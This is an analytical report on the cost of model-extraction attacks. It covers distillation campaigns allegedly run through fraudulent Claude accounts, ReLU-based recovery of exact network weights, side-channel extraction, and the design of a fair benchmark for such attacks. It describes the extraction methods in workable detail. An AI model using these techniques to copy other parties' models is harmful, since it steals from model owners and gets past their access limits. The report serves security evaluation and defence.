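Queries vary widely in size. One may return a single label for a tiny photograph, and another may return several pages of code. The NightVision attack used up to about 800 billion tokens per model to estimate a few architectural properties, far more text than most attackers would need to train a useful substitute.

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest relating the number of queries to the difficulty of the target. One way is to divide by the size of the target's training set:

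$$\text{queries per training example}=\frac{\text{number of queries}}{\text{number of training examples}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the older data-free attack that sent 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier used 400 queries per training image. The newer attack that matched its accuracy with 10,000 queries used 0.2. This ratio is most helpful when the targets' training sets differ in size, because 50,000 queries are a lot for a classifier trained on 5,000 images and very few for one trained on a million. But outsiders rarely know the size of a closed model's training set. A ratio of 1 also has no special meaning, because a query and a training example don't carry the same amount of information.

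Dividing the number of queries by the number of parameters works well for comparing attacks that solve for the parameters themselves. Extracting a logistic regression model takes about one query per parameter. A 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. The ratio is of very little use for attacks that only imitate the target. ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so an attacker who copies its behaviour with 45,000 queries has used about 0.002 per parameter. That is about 15,000 times fewer than in the 2020 attack, but it doesn't show greater efficiency because the attacker hasn't recovered any of the parameters.

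Measuring cost in money avoids some of these problems, since the price of a query usually reflects how much computing it takes. It also lets training, labour and equipment go into the same total. But the owner of a service sets the price of its queries, and could make attacks look more expensive by raising it. Prices also differ between customers and change from year to year. A benchmark that reports money should therefore also report the physical quantities behind it (queries, tokens, processor hours, working hours), so that readers can apply current prices.

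### How many queries do real attackers get?

Most experiments on image classifiers used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. To find out whether deployed models allow that many, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The table compares their answers with the number of queries used in 40 papers on model stealing.

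| Queries | Papers using this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Practitioners tend to allow outsiders no queries, very few or unlimited queries, while researchers mostly study the range in between. The research is still relevant because an attack that needs 50,000 queries also works where queries are unlimited. Such an attack would fit within the limits of between 16.7% and 24.1% of the practitioners. The exact share is unknown because the survey has a single category for limits from 1,000 to 100,000.

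The percentages are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Grosse and colleagues report that outsiders can't query 48.1% of models, rather than 36.5%, probably because the two questions were worded differently. The respondents volunteered through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and most worked in Europe or North America. The survey dates from 2023 and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the limits on today's chatbots.

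The survey counted both clients and employees as insiders. An attacker who signs up as a customer may therefore get more queries than the table suggests by paying for a subscription. A monitoring defence could also leave the attacker with fewer queries. Oliynyk and colleagues cite one that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100, even where the stated limit is much higher.

Reported real-world campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese AI developers used Claude models to train their own, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

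| Accused company | Alleged exchanges | Compared with a research budget of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 3 times |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 68 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 260 times |

DeepSeek's alleged total is not far above what a university team might use, while MiniMax's is much larger. The last column gives only a sense of scale, however, because a query to an image classifier is very different from an exchange with Claude. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would hardly have affected a campaign spread evenly over that many accounts. A limit per account is therefore a poor measure of what a well-funded attacker can collect.

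Anthropic doesn't say what the exchanges cost. If each cost 1 to 10 cents, 16 million would cost $160,000 to $1.6 million. Long programming tasks could cost much more, and shared subscriptions could lower the cost.

These claims come only from Anthropic. Its post doesn't include replies from the three companies, and outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its competitors, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. But only the provider can see all the traffic to its models, so there may be no better-placed source for the numbers.

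NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It alleges that the six have together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. These figures are too vague to compare with a research budget, since "billions" could mean two billion or several hundred billion.

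At least one detail in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates of the copying are wrong. They also say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude, but the similarities between models described earlier can't prove this.

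The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it doesn't include the cost of data obtained by distillation. Whether or not the advisory's allegations are true, the same problem affects estimates of what an attack costs. Counting only the final training run gives a low figure for a substitute model, as it does for any other model.

### What exact weights cost

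Recovering a network's exact weights takes far more queries per parameter than imitating the network. The recovery methods work on networks that use ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. Each ReLU neuron has inputs at which it switches on. On one side of such a point, the neuron contributes nothing to the output, and on the other its contribution grows linearly.

Suppose $x$ is such a point for a neuron in the first hidden layer, with weights $a$. The attacker queries the target at $x$ and at two points a tiny step $\epsilon$ away, in opposite directions along $\Delta$. Everything else in the network behaves like a straight line over so short a distance and cancels out, leaving

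$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}=g\,|a\cdot\Delta|$$

where $g$ is the neuron's influence on the output. If the neuron has weights 3 and −6 and $g$ is 2, changing one input at a time gives 6 and 12. The attacker learns that the second weight is twice as large as the first, and combined steps show that the two have opposite signs. She still doesn't know on which side of the point the neuron is switched on, so she has to find its overall sign separately. Once she has a whole layer, she moves on to the next.

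The differences the attacker measures are tiny, so the method would fail against an interface that returns only labels or rounded probabilities, no matter how many queries she made.

The 2020 attack found the signs by trying every combination in a layer, which takes twice as long for each additional neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a much faster method, but they published timings only for finding the signs. For a network with eight hidden layers, this took 30 minutes on a computer with 256 processor cores, or 128 core-hours.

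*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* put both methods into one codebase and timed them on the same laptop processor. For the second layer of a network with 30 neurons per layer, the old sign search would have taken about 62 days, and the new one took 6.5 seconds. Finding the weights took about 42 seconds in both cases. Researchers had thought that finding the signs took the most time, and timings from the separate codebases still suggested this, but in the shared codebase finding the weights took longer than the new sign search.

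With further improvements, the researchers calculate that they can extract a network with 16,721 parameters, trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, in 98 minutes. The earlier methods needed at least 150 minutes. The time for a larger network can't be estimated by scaling these figures in proportion to its size. Every layer in the following table has 16 neurons and 272 parameters.

| Training data | Hidden layers in the network | Layer attacked | Average time | Queries per parameter |
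|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 2nd | 7 seconds | 250 |
| MNIST | 2 | 2nd | 19 seconds | 710 |
| MNIST | 8 | 2nd | 8 minutes | 1,900 |
| MNIST | 3 | 2nd | 31 minutes | 36,000 |
| MNIST | 3 | 3rd | 19 hours | 160,000 |
| MNIST | 8 | 4th | Unfinished after 36 hours | – |

Attack times for layers of the same size ranged from seven seconds to more than a day and a half. Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can reach them only through earlier layers, which block some of the signals. Networks trained on MNIST are harder than those trained on random data because many of their neurons rarely switch on. Earlier researchers had tested the full attack only on networks trained on random data, so their times probably underestimate how long it takes on networks trained on real data.

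Attack time also depends on the random numbers used at the start of training. The researchers trained two MNIST networks with 64 neurons per layer, identically except for those numbers. Attacking the second layer took an average of 8 minutes in one and 77 minutes in the other. This may be why the second layer took longer in the network with three hidden layers than in the one with eight, since those two also started from different random numbers.

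The attack's own random choices can determine whether it succeeds. The 31 minutes in the table are an average of four runs on the same layer. One run recovered every neuron correctly in 54 seconds. The other three each took over 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 of the 16 neurons wrong. The four runs took about two hours in total and produced one correct result, so two hours is a better estimate of the computing time needed for one success than 54 seconds or 31 minutes. An attacker who could recognise the correct result immediately might run all four at once and stop after 54 seconds, using less than four minutes of computing time in total.

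The published times also leave out some of the work. One optional step increases the precision of the recovered weights, and for MNIST networks it can take 33 times as long as finding them. The researchers argue that an attacker can skip this step or run it later. They also propose running the next layer's extraction in parallel for every possible combination of uncertain signs. With ten uncertain neurons, that means 1,024 extractions, most of which would stop early with an error. The attacker wouldn't wait much longer but would pay for a lot more computing.

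### The price of not knowing the architecture

These attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the target has and how wide they are. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) removed that assumption. The attack guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. A wrong guess leaves a recognisable pattern in the results.

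One version looks for the pattern while recovering the weights, and the other looks for it while recovering the signs. The second version is faster but works only if no layer is wider than the one before it. In the table, 80-40-20-1 means a network with 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output.

| Network | Parameters | Known architecture (2020 method) | Unknown, using signs | Unknown, using weights |
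|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 661 | 66.8 s | Doesn't apply | 65.7 s* |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,151 | 17.3 s | 18.7 s | 34.5 s* |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,081 | 40.0 s | 58.6 s | 292.7 s* |
| 40-50-60-10 | 5,720 | – | Doesn't apply | 370.8 s |
| 784-64-64-10 | 55,050 | – | 2,640.5 s | 9,036.6 s |

Keeping the architecture secret adds little protection for networks this small. In the version based on signs, which gives a cleaner comparison, the attack took 8% longer for one network and 47% longer for the other when the attacker didn't know the architecture. The first row doesn't show that an attacker does slightly better without knowing the architecture, because in the runs with an asterisk Shen and colleagues supplied the correct signs instead of recovering them.

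For 80-40-20-1, which attack is more efficient depends on whether we measure time or queries. The sign-based version took 47% longer than the 2020 method but used about 19% fewer queries. It would probably be cheaper against a service that charges for each query, and more expensive against a model on the attacker's own computer.

The largest network, which Shen and colleagues trained on real data, took 44 minutes to extract. The attack recovered over seven times as many parameters per minute as the 98-minute attack, but the comparison means little because the hardware and network shapes differed, and one network returned ten scores while the other returned one.

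The attack would also take longer than 44 minutes against an online service. It made about 8.4 million queries, or more than 3,000 a second, which was possible only because the target ran locally. At ten queries a second, it would take almost ten days. The queries would cost about $8,400 at an assumed $1 per 1,000, while renting a server for 44 minutes would probably cost a few dollars. The 44 minutes mostly measures computing time, so it leaves out most of what an attacker would pay for.

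These results are for small networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Neither study extracts a modern image classifier or a language model, and the runs still unfinished after 36 hours are a reason not to extrapolate the results to deep networks.

### What side-channel attacks take for granted

In a side-channel attack, the attacker may not need to send any queries, so some of these attacks would score zero in a comparison based on queries. Most of what they require must be in place before the attack starts. In *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 attacks that use power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, and found that all of them share three assumptions: the attacker is physically close to a device that has no countermeasures, she can record and analyse its signals, and she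 owns an identical device to practise on.

Attacks that recover the weights assume even more. The attacker usually guesses the value of a weight, calculates how much power the chip should use for a given input, and compares the prediction with her recordings. The guess that fits best over many inputs is probably right. To make the predictions, she has to know the inputs and the architecture. Of the 11 attacks that recover weights, four first work out the architecture from the same kind of recordings. The other seven assume the architecture is already known, so their cost should include the cost of finding it.

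The cost of meeting these assumptions depends heavily on who the attacker is. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. The employee pays nothing for physical access, whereas an outsider might have to bribe someone or break in. An identical device could be a cheap phone, an expensive medical scanner, or a company's own accelerator that isn't for sale. The attacker can reuse a purchased device for every target of the same kind, but has to get close to each target separately.

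It is harder to estimate how much the assumption of no countermeasures lowers an attack's cost. Chip designers can shield a device to reduce its emissions, or use masking, which mixes random values into a calculation so that power use no longer depends on the secret values. Such defences may make an attack more expensive or stop it from working, so the published cost of an attack tested only on unprotected chips is a minimum.

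Attackers also save work by assuming that the target has an ordinary design. For instance, all the attacks on architecture in the review assume that image filters are square. Horváth and colleagues ran a 1×4 filter and a 2×2 filter on a commercial FPGA board and found that the two recordings looked very similar, which is unsurprising because the numbers of multiplications differ by less than 0.5% for the images they used. An attacker could tell the filters apart by a slight difference in timing, but only if she had first recorded many kinds of filter on her own device. Skipping that step saves work but makes the attack less likely to succeed on an unusual model.

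### Cost per success

To combine all this, one can add up the costs and divide by the expected number of successes. If an attacker tries once on each of $n$ targets,

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{E+nc}{np}$$

where $E$ is the cost of equipment, $c$ is the cost of one attempt, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

In an invented example, attack X costs $200 a try and succeeds 10% of the time. Attack Y costs $1,000 a try and succeeds 80% of the time, but requires $20,000 of equipment.

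| Targets | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $26,250 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $3,750 |
| 34 | $2,000 | $1,985 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

X is cheaper for up to 33 targets and Y is cheaper for 34 or more, so the cheaper attack depends on the attacker. A competitor who wants one particular model would spend less on X, while a gang that copies models in bulk would spend less on Y. A laboratory that already owns the equipment would also spend less on Y, which would cost it $1,250 per success from the start.

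An attacker who fails with Y can reuse the equipment, so if she keeps trying until she breaks into a single target, she will spend $21,250 on average, rather than $26,250. With X, she will need ten tries on average, which cost $2,000, but to have a 90% chance of success she needs enough money for 22 tries, or $4,400.

That calculation assumes that every try has the same 10% chance. X might instead always work on one model in ten and never on the others, for example because it needs an interface that few services offer. Across many targets, the cost per success would still be $2,000. But for someone who wants one particular model, there would be a 90% chance that X would never work, however much they spent. A benchmark can distinguish these cases by attacking each target several times.

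A success rate based on few attempts also makes the cost very uncertain. If the 10% came from one success in ten tries on different targets, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.25% to 45%, and the cost per success from about $450 to $80,000. Low success rates make the estimate most uncertain, because the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The cost of file attacks is less uncertain, since researchers have measured their success rate on thousands of distinct models.

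### What a price can't capture

Cost per success doesn't account for how much each attack recovers. If X recovers a layer width and Y recovers all the weights, an attacker who wants a working model has no use for X, even though X is cheaper for a single target. Two attacks that both recover "the weights" may also differ in precision, since some side-channel attacks recover only the equivalent of 7 or 8 bits of each 32-bit number.

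A few wrong signs can make a copied network behave quite differently from the original. *Beyond Slow Signs* tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. With one neuron's sign reversed, the copy agreed with the original on about 94.5% of the test inputs. With five wrong signs, agreement fell to between 55% and 68%. If one attack gets every sign right and another gets five wrong, counting both as successes would favour the less accurate one, which may well cost less.

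An attacker may also want only part of what the model does. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study in which substitute models scored higher, with the same number of queries, when they had to copy only some of the target's classes. Someone who needs to recognise only three kinds of road sign can therefore get a good result with fewer queries than copying the whole classifier would take. Whether this counts as a more efficient attack or as a smaller theft depends on the definitions used.

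An evaluator can put a value on what the attacker gets and subtract the cost. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by that value exceeds the cost of trying. But the value depends on who wants it. A faithful copy of a fraud detector could be worth millions to a criminal who wants to get past it and almost nothing to a rival bank with a good detector of its own. The owner's loss is a different amount, and may be large even if copying the model took only a few minutes.

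A more practical way to compare methods is to fix the result and compare the cost of reaching it. The result could be 90% fidelity on a given classifier, or all the weights of a given network recovered to six digits. A file attack and a query attack can both reach 90% fidelity, so their costs for that result can be compared fairly. The file attack also yields the exact weights, which a benchmark should record separately rather than convert into money.

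Some of the risks an attacker takes can't sensibly be given a price. An employee who steals a model risks prison, and a company that trains on a competitor's answers risks a lawsuit and its reputation. A government agency may not care about any of these. Estimates of attack time also go out of date quickly. The time needed to recover signs fell from 62 days to a few seconds, so an owner who decided in 2020 that a small network was safe because the attack took too long would have been right for only about three years.

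## What would a fair benchmark look like?

A fair benchmark should be designed around a single question, since different questions require different samples. The benchmark specified here compares how much each attack recovers from image classifiers when all attackers have the same access and budget. Image classifiers are suitable because they run in phone apps, on chips and behind online services, so all four routes apply to them. They are also small enough for a research group to train dozens. A version for language models could keep the same structure but would need other targets and measures.

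### The specification

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Targets | 100 classifiers: 40 open-weight, 40 stand-ins and 20 closed. No two share pre-trained weights |
| Access levels | Labels; labels and probabilities; a device that runs the model; a device and a measuring probe |
| Attacker's data | One pool of photographs of the same kinds of objects, and one list of public pre-trained models |
| Query budgets | 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, including queries used to check progress |
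| Other budgets | Four hours on one GPU per run, or two working days per target for manual attacks |
| Repeats | Three runs per target for automated attacks, of which two must succeed |

The open-weight targets are well-known public models, so anyone can repeat those tests and compare the results with those in older papers. The operators make the stand-ins by privately fine-tuning open-weight models and adding the limits of a commercial service. Without the fine-tuning, an attacker might recognise a public model from its answers and download it. For the closed targets, a trusted third-party tester checks the results against the true weights. The 40:40:20 mix of targets is unlikely to match the models in use, so anyone who wants a rate for deployed models would need to reweight the results.

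Every model file on the benchmark's devices is encrypted. If its operators left a third of the files unprotected, an attack that only reads unencrypted files would succeed on that third, so its score would only reflect the operators' choice. The share of deployed models that are unprotected has to come from surveys of real apps.

The benchmark has three tracks, each with its own definition of success:

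- **Property recovery.** The attacker must find the number of layers and the type of each one.
- **Behavioural copying.** The substitute must close at least half the gap between a baseline's fidelity and 100%. The baseline is the same starting model, trained on the same photographs without the target's answers. If it reaches 86%, the attack needs 93%.
- **Weight recovery.** After the tester has matched the order and scale of the neurons, no weight may be off by more than 1% of the largest weight in its layer.

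A file attack that yields the exact weights succeeds in all three tracks. Entrants can submit a data-free attack to the copying track without using the pool of photographs.

Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend that testers check whether the attacker's photographs overlap with the target's training or test data, and that they keep standard test sets whole, because attacks tested on different fractions of them are hard to compare. Testers should also report the target's accuracy beside the substitute's, since 85% accuracy is a good result for a substitute if the target has 86%, but a poor one if the target has 97%.

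### What the results might look like

The numbers in this table are invented. Attack A, the simplest possible query attack, sends random photographs from the pool and trains on the answers. Attack B selects its queries. Each attack had 10,000 queries.

| Track | Attack and access | Ran on | Succeeded | Success rate (95% range) | Could not run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A, labels | 96 | 48 | 50% (40–60%) | 4 (service refused the images) |
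| Copying | B, labels | 60 | 36 | 60% (47–71%) | 40 (unsupported image size) |
| Properties | C, probabilities | 80 | 20 | 25% (17–35%) | 20 (no probabilities returned) |
| Properties | D, device and probe | 10 | 0 | 0% (up to 26%) | 90 (no matching device) |
| Weights | E, device memory | 24 | 9 | 38% (21–57%) | 76 (no staff time) |
| Weights | F, device and probe | 0 | – | Unknown | 100 (no working code) |

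Attack B's success rate is ten points higher than attack A's, but B couldn't run on 40 of the targets, which may have been harder. Suppose both attacks ran on 58 of the targets, where A succeeded 33 times (57%) and B 35 times (60%). On the other 38 targets that A attacked, it succeeded 15 times (39%). Most of B's lead would then come from leaving out targets on which A did poorly.

The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. If both attacks succeeded on the same 27 of the 58 targets, then A alone succeeded on six and B alone on eight. Tossing a fair coin 14 times gives a split at least that uneven about 79% of the time.

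C's 25% should also be compared with a baseline. If always guessing the most common architecture would give the right answer for 18 of the same 80 targets, C has found very little. The full results should therefore include the baseline's score for every target.

### How many targets are enough?

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent targets, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

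$$d=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The margin of error is widest when the rate is 50%. To estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, a benchmark needs $3.84\times 0.25/0.01$, or about 96 targets. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 384. At the 10-point margin, the panel of 100 has only four targets to spare for cases where an attack can't run.

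Results for part of the panel are less precise. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 points for the 40 stand-ins and 22 points for the 20 closed models. Reweighting the results to a population with 80% closed models gives a margin of about 18 points, because most of the estimate then depends on those 20 models.

The formula breaks down when an attack never succeeds, since it gives a margin of zero. For attack D, one can ask instead how high the true rate could be if ten failures in a row still had a 5% chance of happening:

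$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p\approx 26\%$$

Ten failures are therefore compatible with an attack that works on a quarter of all targets. To show that the success rate is below 5%, the testers would need 59 failures and no successes. Running D six times on each of ten devices would not be enough, because repeated runs on one target give no information about other targets.

Testing two attacks on the same targets gives a more precise comparison than testing each on its own sample. If each attack is tested on a separate set of 96 targets and succeeds on about half, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates is 14 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 96 targets and their results differ on only a fifth of them, the margin is about 9 points.

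### Lessons from robustness benchmarks

Researchers who study how to fool models with slightly altered inputs had a similar problem, because they kept publishing defences that looked strong when the tests were weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein tried it on more than 50 published models, and nearly all were less robust than their papers had reported. For 13 of them, the share of images classified correctly under attack was over 10 percentage points lower than reported.

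*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. The organisers run the attacks themselves instead of copying scores from papers. They may temporarily list a model using its authors' figures, but they mark the entry "unverified" and may remove it if the authors never supply the model. An extraction benchmark can adopt all of these practices.

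A fair benchmark can also adapt AutoAttack's warning. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use the model's internals and one uses only its outputs. An attacker who sees more should do at least as well, so AutoAttack issues a warning if the output-only attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three. The organisers added this check after testing a model whose paper claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and restarting the output-only attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%. An extraction benchmark could issue a similar warning when an attack that uses only labels beats every attack that uses probabilities on the same target, since this would suggest that the attacks using probabilities are badly tuned.

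Other parts of RobustBench don't transfer to an extraction benchmark. Its attackers know the whole model, whereas an extraction attacker with that knowledge would have nothing left to recover. It excludes models with random outputs because they are hard to test, but an extraction benchmark can't leave out services that vary their answers as a defence. RobustBench also gets thousands of results from each model, one per image. When the organisers repeated the test with different random numbers, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.02 points. An extraction benchmark can't match that precision because a whole attack produces only one substitute.

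*VanillaBench* (July 2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness, but criticises it for leaving out ordinary models as a point of comparison. RobustBench's main leaderboard does include one, in last place, with 94.78% accuracy on normal images and 0% under attack. The extraction benchmark needs the same kind of comparison, so it should include an undefended version of every defended target.

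In April 2026, the best score on the main RobustBench leaderboard was 73.71%, up from 66.56% in 2021. No entry had a listed publication date after 2024. The best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, so the problem isn't solved, but researchers may have moved on to other problems or stopped submitting their models.

### Would a real attacker do this?

Standard attacks can be strong without being realistic. Many attacks in research compute gradients, which measure how each small change to an input affects the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues described a gap between research on fooling models and what practitioners see. They worked with people in industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection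 Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, and describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence, because successful attackers have little reason to explain their methods. The evidence also concerns fooling models rather than copying them. Companies have alleged large copying campaigns, in which the accused collected a model's answers and trained on them. Attack A does the same on a smaller scale, which is why the benchmark includes it. Anyone who proposes a more complicated attack should have to show that it beats A on the same targets.

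Attacks that assume unusual access still belong in the benchmark. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that testing a defence against attackers with more knowledge gives a better estimate of the worst case. The results should show which attacks have been documented outside research, so that readers who care only about likely attackers can skip the rest.

### When targets share a base model

The calculation of 96 targets assumes that the targets are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are not independent, because they share many features and an attacker who starts her substitute from the same public base has an advantage against all of them.

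One RobustBench entry, for example, added a new component to a model that was already on the leaderboard. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.56% for the original. Testers then tried altered images that they had made for the original model. These worked better than the standard attacks, lowering the new model's score to 64.20%, below the original's.

If $n$ targets come in families of $m$ with the same base model, they are worth roughly

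$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent targets. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if results within a family are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a benchmark has 96 targets made from 12 base models, eight from each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. They are worth only about 21 independent targets, and the margin of error is 21 points instead of 10. Fine-tuning more versions hardly helps, because 12 base models can never be worth more than 24 independent targets at that correlation.

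This is why no two targets in the specification share pre-trained weights. The rule doesn't guarantee that the targets are independent, because they can still share an architecture or training data, so the operators should check whether successes cluster among models that do. Outsiders can't see which base model a closed model was built on, so the third-party tester has to check it.

The rule would be wrong for a benchmark that estimates how many deployed models are vulnerable. If half of all products contain the same public model, a representative sample has to include many copies of it. The benchmark's operators would then need a larger sample and should calculate the margin of error from the model families.

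### Tuning and adaptive attackers

Each attack gets 100 GPU hours of tuning on ten practice models outside the panel, and its settings are then frozen. Equal computing time is fairer than an equal number of settings, because a slow attack could use far more computing than a fast one to try the same 20 settings. It still favours attacks that are quick to train, as a real attacker's budget would. If an attack's developers don't take part, the operators tune it and say so in the results.

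A fair benchmark would let attacks adjust their own settings during a run. Croce and Hein took a popular attack whose step size is usually chosen by hand and made it adapt the step size as it runs. Using the standard measure of the model's error, the new version beat the best of six hand-set versions on 32 of 43 models. Self-adjusting attacks would also make the benchmark's results depend less on who tuned the attacks.

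Frozen attacks are a weak test of a defence designed to stop them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adapted attacks to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and bypassed seven of them. The extraction benchmark therefore has a second round for defended targets, in which an attack team gets a full description of the defence and two weeks to adapt its method.

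The adaptive results belong in a separate column because they take more labour and some defences will attract more effort than others. RobustBench treats standard and adaptive attacks as complementary, and lists the AutoAttack score beside the lowest score anyone has found. The choice of score can change the ranking. The model MeanSparse would be first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an adapted attack reduced its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

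### Sealed targets and retirement

Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already fit two popular public targets too closely. On one of them, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, and that gap is little help in predicting how they would do on other targets.

The operators therefore keep the 40 stand-ins sealed. Attack teams submit programs, which the operators run on offline machines, publishing only the total number of successes. Each team gets two submissions a year, because repeated attempts would reward luck. If a team submitted 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 50%, and their results varied independently, the best would score about 65% on the 40 stand-ins.

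Sealing makes the results harder for outsiders to check. As a compromise, the operators publish ten of the stand-ins each year, with their weights and full results, so that anyone can repeat the old tests. They then replace the published stand-ins with new ones. Year-to-year comparisons should therefore use only the targets present in both years, or the operators should also run the leading older attacks on the new targets.

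A fair benchmark would retire targets on a fixed schedule rather than as soon as every attack can copy them. Such targets no longer help to rank the attacks, but removing them early would lower every attack's success rate even though no attack had become worse.

### Who runs it and who pays?

RobustBench costs very little to run. In 2021, its organisers paid $2 a month for storage, used free web hosting and ran the tests on their universities' servers. For four models they timed, AutoAttack took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one GPU.

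The extraction benchmark would cost much more, mainly because of manual work. The dollar rates in this table are assumptions.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for one query attack | 100 targets × 3 budgets × 3 runs × 4 hours = 3,600 GPU hours | $7,200 at $2 an hour |
| Queries to closed targets for one attack | 20 targets × 3 runs × 100,000 = 6 million | $6,000 at $1 per 1,000 |
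| One memory attack on 24 targets | 48 working days | $24,000 at $500 a day |
| The same memory attack on all 100 targets | 200 working days | $100,000 at $500 a day |

The query cost assumes that the smaller budgets reuse the first part of the largest one. Preparing the targets, tuning the attacks and negotiating with owners would add to the total. A university group could probably run the public part, but the sealed and closed targets need an organisation with secure machines, legal staff and long-term funding.

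Public research funding would be the best way to pay for the benchmark, because model owners want good scores and attack designers want high success rates. If owners do pay, each should pay a fixed fee into a common fund before testing starts and have no say over which results the benchmark's operators publish.

The operators may also have their own attacks. Croce helped create both AutoAttack and RobustBench, which made AutoAttack the standard test. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. RobustBench's organisers promised to switch if another standard attack consistently did better with similar compute. The extraction benchmark should make the same promise and have someone else tune the operators' own attacks.

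### One score or a profile?

Many readers would like one overall score for each attack, so they could see at a glance which attack was best and whether the field was making progress. If the operators don't publish one, someone else will probably average the columns anyway, perhaps with less thought about how to weight them.

A combined score is difficult to make fair because the ranking can depend on how much each track counts. Suppose attack X succeeds on 80% of targets in the copying track and 10% in the weights track, while attack Y succeeds on 50% and 30%. If the tracks count equally, X leads 45 to 40. If the weights track counts twice as much as the copying track, Y leads by about 37 to 33. Neither choice is more correct, because a company that fears a cheap rival service has different priorities from one that wants to keep its exact weights secret.

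Averages are even less suitable for rating a model's security, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticized for reporting average rather than worst-case performance over several attacks. A better summary for a single threat model is the share of targets on which at least one attack succeeded.

The 2021 version of RobustBench had seven leaderboards for different datasets and kinds of alteration. Each ranked models by one number, but there was no total across them, so RobustBench isn't an argument for a single overall score. The language-model benchmark by Liu and colleagues also reports its measures separately.

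The extraction benchmark should report one headline success rate for each track and access level. It should also publish the results for every retired or public target. Readers who need a single number can then calculate one with weights that suit their purpose.
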